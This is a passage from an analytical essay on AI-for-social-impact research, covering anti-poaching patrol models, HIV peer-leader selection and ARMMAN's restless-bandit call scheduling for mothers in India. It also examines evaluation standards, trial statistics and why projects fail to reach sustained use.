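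In a first test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers went to two seldom-patrolled areas that the model had marked as hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91 percent of earlier months. Rangers then spent eight months patrolling 27 areas with either a high or a low predicted threat. According to Perrault and colleagues, the rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometer walked in the high-threat areas. Longer patrols cannot explain the difference, since the snares were counted per kilometer. The test shows that the model can identify where rangers should look, but it does not show how many animals this saved.

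A later result from the Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia is harder to interpret. In his 2022 slides, Tambe reported that rangers there found 101 snares a month in 2018 and 521 a month in 2019, when they were using PAWS. But he had said in his 2021 talk that patrols had also increased, and more patrols would find more snares with any system. Park staff told him that facing more patrols and losing snares had made poachers more aggressive. A ranger had been shot in a gunfight. Tambe said his team had not anticipated this change in the poachers' behavior.

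### Partners, trust and the rival lists

Wilder and colleagues write that the idea of applying influence maximization to peer leaders came from conversations with the social workers, and they warn against starting with a favorite technique and looking for a use. Their account slightly oversimplifies the history, since Tambe's work on Afghanistan had already led him to a similar problem.

They describe trust more concretely. The social workers had been offering services at the drop-in centers for ten years, and an advisory board with members from each center met regularly. Heather Carmichael of My Friend's Place had worried about telling a young person that a computer had chosen them. But the researchers found that young people were much more willing to name their friends when someone first explained that a program would use the answers to choose peer leaders. The paper gives no figures for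 this.

Two other groups published principles for AI for social good in 2020, one led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the other by Nenad Tomašev. Wilder and colleagues think such lists focus on ethics, privacy and trust, which they consider indispensable, but give too little guidance on getting a system to work on site. The lists also differ on simplicity. Floridi's group asks for systems that can be explained to people, while Tomašev's prefers established techniques to new ones. CHANGE does poorly on both counts because it solves a hard optimization problem with a newly invented method, and it is simple only for the staff who operate it.

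The complaint is partly unfair. The first of Floridi's seven factors is falsifiability and incremental deployment, which is close to the advice to run pilots first. Explanations may also matter more at a drop-in center than Wilder and colleagues acknowledge, because a young person could reasonably ask why the program did not choose him.

By May 2021 Tambe had condensed his own list to three lessons, which he repeated in 2022. The first is that social impact and innovation in AI advance together. The second is that partnerships with communities, nonprofits and governments are crucial, and that researchers should avoid becoming gatekeepers of the technology. The third is that researchers must attend to the whole pipeline, not just the algorithm.

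The 2020 article's lesson on partnerships was about researchers in other disciplines. The advice had since changed, and Tambe now wanted nonprofits to be able to use the tools themselves. PAWS came closest to this because his team was building it into SMART, software that more than 800 protected areas had adopted to record patrols. In the HIV trial, the research team still trained the peer leaders and ran their check-ins.

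Tambe told his 2021 audience that he had learned the value of visiting in person when he sought data from wildlife officials in Uganda. He had expected them to send it after a few emails, but they kept telling him to come. He got the data only after he had flown to Kampala and toured the parks. In his 2022 slides, he also warned against "helicopter science", in which researchers fly in, collect what they need and leave.

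The claim that impact and innovation go together is harder to accept as a general rule. Train delays and unknown friendships did force Tambe's group to invent new algorithms. But an AI laboratory chose these projects and published them as AI research, and it probably would not have chosen a problem that needed only a spreadsheet. The claim is also somewhat at odds with the 2020 article's advice that older methods may work better when data are scarce.

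### Separate standards for reviewers

Academic careers in AI depend heavily on conference papers, and reviewers usually look for a better algorithm. Perrault and colleagues argue that this puts social impact research at a disadvantage, because much of the effort goes into partnerships, modeling and evaluation. A social work journal might publish a careful description of a problem on its own, but an AI conference generally would not unless the researchers had also built and deployed something.

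The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the field's main conferences, had already begun to respond. It made social impact the theme of its AAAI-19 program on emerging topics and had a special track for such work by 2020. Perrault and colleagues cite the track's call for papers to support their case, so their article did not prompt the track's creation. The call lists three reasons for treating this work separately: collecting data can be slow and costly, modeling the problem may require close work with experts, and field studies take time.

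For the 2021 conference, AAAI told reviewers to grade papers on seven criteria: the significance of the problem, engagement with the literature (including work outside computer science), novelty, justification of the approach, quality of evaluation, support for follow-up work, and promise for social impact. A paper would typically need high scores on some, but not all of them.

These criteria only partly reflect the principles behind them. A paper that used existing techniques got the lowest grade for novelty, even if it contributed a new experimental design. A rigorous field trial of an old algorithm would therefore have needed higher grades on other criteria to compensate. The top grade for evaluation required real-world data and thorough analysis but no field test, so a study of past records like the one from Mumbai could have earned it. AAAI (2024) kept both rules for its 2025 conference.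 *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) criticizes the underlying ideal of a project that both invents a method and deploys it.

AAAI's (2026) call for the 2027 conference replaces the novelty criterion with significance to the AI community. Reviewers can now give credit for evidence on when and why AI improves outcomes in practice, even if the algorithm is old. The track's organizers are Andrew Perrault, who led the 2020 article, and Bryan Wilder, who led the trial paper.

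## The principles in later projects and under criticism, 2021 to 2026

Tambe's largest project after he left USC followed most of the principles his group had published. The partner was ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit whose mMitra program phones pregnant women and new mothers with a recorded health message every week until the child is a year old. About 90 percent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. In *Decisions and Deployment*, a review of the whole project, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report that about 22 percent of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they have time for only a few hundred calls a week.

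### Choosing which mothers to call

The researchers first built a model that predicted who would drop out, but its predictions alone were not enough to decide whom to call each week. After working through designs with ARMMAN, they switched to a restless bandit, a model for dividing limited help among many people whose situations change whether or not they get help.

The model classifies a woman as listening in a given week if she stays on the line for more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and as not listening otherwise. Her chance of listening the next week depends on whether she is listening now and whether a health worker calls her, which gives four probabilities for each woman.

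Suppose two women have stopped listening. Each has a 10 percent chance of listening next week without a call and a 50 percent chance with one. Once they are listening, the first woman has a 90 percent chance of continuing each week and the second has a 50 percent chance. If nobody calls again, one call adds an average of two weeks of listening for the first woman and two-thirds of a week for the second, so the health worker should call the first. The program ranks women by a score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest reward for leaving a woman alone that would make a planner indifferent between calling her and not calling.

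A new participant has no listening record from which to estimate these probabilities. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed from week to week. They then used each new woman's age, education, income and other registration details to guess her cluster.

Their trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups. One group got no extra calls. In the other two, staff called about 225 women a week for seven weeks, chosen by the algorithm in one group and by date of enrollment in the other. A second trial, with 9,000 women, added a version of the model trained to produce good call lists instead of accurate probabilities. Killian and colleagues had tried the same idea on past tuberculosis records, but in this trial health workers made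 the calls.

In both trials, the researchers counted "engagement drops". For each week, they worked out how many fewer women were listening than at the start, then added up the weekly figures. A woman who stopped listening for three weeks counted as three drops.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Women in each group | about 7,668 | 3,000 |
| Calls in each group that received them | about 225 a week for 7 weeks | 300 a week for 6 weeks |
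| Drops in the group without extra calls | 1,944 | 1,765 |
| Drops prevented by calling in order of enrollment | 101 | not tested |
| Drops prevented by the model trained for accuracy | 622 | 181 |
| Drops prevented by the model trained for good call lists | not tested | 560 |

In the first trial, the algorithm prevented 32 percent of the drops, or 622 over seven weeks. That means only about 89 more women listening in an average week, out of 7,668. The advantage over no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Mate and colleagues also call the advantage over calling in order of enrollment significant, but its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

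Neither trial tested the obvious simple rule of calling women who have stopped listening. In the first week, the algorithm chose only such women, while 36 percent of the calls made in order of enrollment went to women who were already listening. Some of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from calling women who had stopped listening, whom staff could have identified with a spreadsheet.

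The second trial supports judging a model by its decisions, since the version trained for good call lists prevented three times as many drops as the version trained for accuracy. It also raises a question about the first result, because the accuracy-trained approach prevented about 0.4 drops per call in the first trial and 0.1 in the second. Between the trials, the researchers had changed how they estimated the probabilities. They also made about three times as many calls per woman in the second, which would have taken them further down the list. Verma and colleagues present both results without discussing the fall.

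ARMMAN began using the system, named SAHELI, in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. The research project ended in summer 2025. Verma and colleagues do not say whether ARMMAN has kept the system running since.

### From listening to health

The messages are meant to improve health, which the first two trials did not measure. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Listenership*, a registered trial with 34,453 women who had enrolled between October and December 2023. They randomly split each month's enrollees in half and ran the algorithm on both halves. Health workers called the 4,495 women it chose in one half, while those it chose in the other half were only recorded, as a comparison group. Months later, interviewers who didn't know which group each woman was in asked roughly 1,550 women from the two groups up to 23 questions about their health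 knowledge and habits.

Among the October and November enrollees, 30.6 percent of the women who had been called were still taking calcium pills after giving birth, compared with 24.4 percent of the others (p = 0.041). For iron pills, the figures were 28.3 and 23.4 percent (p = 0.098). The largest difference was on a question about the baby's birth weight, with scores of 83.6 and 76.6 percent (p = 0.008). The December enrollees showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to these women already listening more.

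This is weak evidence. Even if the calls had no effect, about one of the 23 questions would be expected to produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and two did. The researchers also describe the birth weight question as a test of whether the mother knew her baby's weight, but nearly all the women in both groups said they knew it. The scoring accepted only answers of 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, so a mother who correctly reported a lighter baby got no credit. The result may therefore reflect the babies' weights more than what their mothers had learned.

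The comparison was also no longer fully random. Dasgupta and colleagues left out the 23 percent of chosen women who did not answer the health worker's call, but they could not leave out the women in the other half who would not have answered. Women who answer may differ in other ways from those who don't. The researchers matched the groups on their Whittle indices, which accounts for those differences only as far as the index captures them. An earlier trial, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024), kept everyone the algorithm chose, and its results were inconclusive.

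No group in the health trial received calls chosen without the algorithm, so even a clear result would have shown only that calls help, not that the algorithm's choices improved anyone's health.

### Why projects stall

ARMMAN is unusual in having used its system for years. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, by Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), examines why many projects never reach that kind of sustained use. Its senior author is Amulya Yadav, who built HEALER as a student at the center. The team drew on interviews with 26 researchers, 21 of them in the United States, and on its own experience to cover 38 projects, 23 of which it lists as deployed. That share is probably higher than in the field as a whole, because the team recruited people who had published such work. Majumdar and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that 72 percent of projects never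 leave research and development.

Publication is the first obstacle. One participant said that a doctoral student could spend months on engineering for a partner while classmates published three papers a year. Another used to "smuggle" fieldwork into papers about methods and worked on technical improvements that were "not that useful". Yadav himself describes adding trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers. These accounts count against Tambe's lesson that social impact and AI innovation advance together, because some of the innovation was added to get the work published.

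Money is another problem. Grants may pay for a prototype but rarely for project management, infrastructure or years of maintenance. One participant's group gave wildlife organizations money to hire people to maintain a system, but this still didn't work because the organizations needed more support than students could provide. Turnover makes things harder because volunteers leave soon after training and students graduate.

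Managers and front-line workers may also want different things. A senior official welcomed one group's plan for AI in wildlife conservation, but the rangers told the researchers, "we just need better shoes." They also wanted better guns, because the poachers had better ones. A project can therefore have a partner's formal agreement and still lack the cooperation of the people who would have to use the AI.

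One account closely matches the center's founding project. An anonymous participant who had worked on HIV prevention among homeless youth said that a social work research team recruited the young people and ran the program, with its own funding and in space at the drop-in centers. The participant thought the partner would have loved to continue if the researchers could have kept delivering the program, but could not have run it alone. CHANGE had reduced the interviewing and computing, but not the work of training peer leaders and meeting them every week. Majumdar and colleagues nevertheless list the project as deployed.

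Housing raises a different difficulty, because caseworkers already decide who gets scarce places and may know things a model does not. Majumdar and colleagues describe a North American project that used predictions to allocate homelessness services. Its researchers found that matching people to services by predicted outcomes could reduce repeat homelessness, and that showing decision-makers the predictions changed whom they prioritized. Later work found that caseworkers mostly followed consistent patterns, but when they used discretion, they often improved outcomes in less obvious cases. The project has reached pilots and policy advocacy, but not regular use.

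### Stricter standards for evidence

Bryan Wilder, who led the analysis of the center's HIV trial, has since criticized what the field rewards. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards*, Wilder and Angela Zhou of USC (2025) accept that a project which both invents a method and deploys it is a worthy ideal. But they argue that if only such projects earn credit, researchers will steer partners toward problems that need new methods, even when the partners have more urgent problems.

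They also want credit to go to work that applies standard tools well and work that develops methods others could plausibly use. They want researchers to compare complex models with very simple ones, such as a prediction from a single variable. A simple tool is easier to maintain after the researchers leave, and if it does nearly as well, a small nonprofit may not need anything else.

For deployed systems, they ask for stronger evidence:

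- Pilot tests should show whether a system is feasible and what goes wrong. They should not be the basis for claims about its effect.
- Researchers should register a trial's methods and planned analysis before collecting data, and check that it is large enough to detect a plausible effect.
- They should explain why the outcome they measure matters to participants, especially if they chose it because a digital platform already records it.
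- If an algorithm works on a whole group, the trial should ideally assign whole groups at random.

Wilder and Zhou criticize no project by name, and they do not apply these standards to the center or ARMMAN themselves. The first HIV pilots fall short of the standard for pilots because the 2017 paper, which Wilder co-wrote, used them to claim a large advantage for the algorithms, although the pilots were most useful for revealing practical problems. He and his colleagues made no such claim based on CHANGE's pilot.

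The later HIV trial used a better outcome measure, behavior instead of conversations, but its randomization was weaker. CHANGE picks leaders for a whole network, so the natural unit to randomize was the deployment, and the team did not do that. Doing so would have been hard, because three drop-in centers needed about two years to host nine deployments. A trial with enough deployments would have required many more centers or many more years.

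ARMMAN's measure of listening is almost exactly Wilder and Zhou's example of an outcome that needs justification. Earlier evaluations provided some justification by linking regular listening to better knowledge and care, though they don't establish that a few more weeks of listening, prompted by a call, have the same benefit. Dasgupta and colleagues were right to look for health effects directly, and they registered their trial. But registration guards against chance findings only if the plan specified the questions and the separate treatment of the December enrollees, and they do not report that it did.

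Wilder and Zhou also warn against simple comparisons of results before and after a system's launch, because other things may have changed at the same time. Tambe's group still relies on such a comparison in *Generative AI for Social Impact*, where Kong, Kim and colleagues (2026), including Tambe, credit their methods with a fivefold increase in snare detection. The figure matches the one from Srepok in Cambodia, where patrols had also increased. They also say the ARMMAN work contributed to a 30 percent reduction in "drop-out rates", although the trials counted weeks without listening, and a woman could miss a week without leaving the program.

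### Technical answers to social problems

Better trials would not satisfy critics who think that such projects start from the wrong question. Majumdar and colleagues cite several of these critics, including Ben Green, who wrote *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019). They accuse such projects of techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve any complex social problem.

The restless bandit illustrates these critics' concern because it treats the number of calls a week as fixed and is used to allocate them as well as possible. Verma and colleagues consider this a strength and recommend models "purpose-built for scarcity". A critic could answer that the limit of 225 calls a week depends on ARMMAN's budget, which is a political and charitable choice, and that rationing calls efficiently may make it easier to leave that budget unchanged. Similarly, an algorithm for choosing peer leaders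 does not address why young people are homeless.

Majumdar and colleagues reply that they do not assume AI is appropriate or sufficient everywhere. They regard it as one tool among several and say that marginalized communities also need better policies and sustained investment in public institutions. ARMMAN's first trial also suggests that how staff use a budget can matter as much as its size. Calling women in order of enrollment had no detectable effect, so paying for more calls of that kind might have achieved little.

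These replies are a better defense of particular projects than of the way researchers choose them. The rangers who wanted shoes had a clear idea of what they needed, but an AI laboratory had little reason to help them get it. Wilder and Zhou's proposals would ease this problem somewhat. Researchers could earn credit without inventing an algorithm, so they would find it easier to recommend a simple one, though they would still get no credit for recommending shoes.

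### Using foundation models to save labor

To reduce the cost of these projects, Tambe and his colleagues proposed in December 2024 to automate part of the research. They would use foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks, to help build each new system. *Towards Foundation-model-based Multiagent System to Accelerate AI for Social Impact* (Zhao, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan. Language models would interview a nonprofit's staff and express their problem mathematically. They would then adapt a general model for allocating resources, test it on simulated participants, and watch for changes after launch. People would remain involved at every stage. The paper uses ARMMAN as its example but reports no results.

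In *Towards Automated Scoping of AI for Social Good Projects*, Emmerson, Ghani and Shi (2025) tested software that searched the web for an organization's goals and problems, looked up suitable AI methods, and wrote a project proposal. In a blind review, its proposals were comparable to 21 from a fellowship program in which an experienced researcher guides the choice of projects. However, a language model had rewritten the human proposals to give them the same format, and the software had no contact with the organizations. The review also could not show whether the intended users, such as rangers, would use the result.

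Some interviewees in the study by Majumdar and colleagues favored foundation models because researchers could reuse them across projects. Others thought a partner would trust a system more if researchers had built it for that partner's problem. Automation would help most with modeling and software, and less with the labor that the drop-in centers could not supply.

Kong and colleagues report more recent work in Ethiopia, where the Ministry of Health is upgrading rural health posts. Their planning tool searches for the upgrades that would bring care within reach of the most people, and a language model helps adjust the plan to experts' advice. They mention deployments in the Afar and Somali regions but give no figures for labor saved or health outcomes.

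They also explain how a language model could turn a manager's priorities into a formula for a planner like ARMMAN's. One example formula gives a woman 1 point if she listens, plus 3 points if she is in one of the two lowest education groups. She gets the 3 points whether or not she listens, so a call cannot change them, and the planner would choose the same women as before. To put women with little schooling first, the formula would have to award the extra points only when they listen. In the proposed workflow, the language model runs simulations and a person chooses among several plans, which could catch the mistake if someone checks which women each plan selects.
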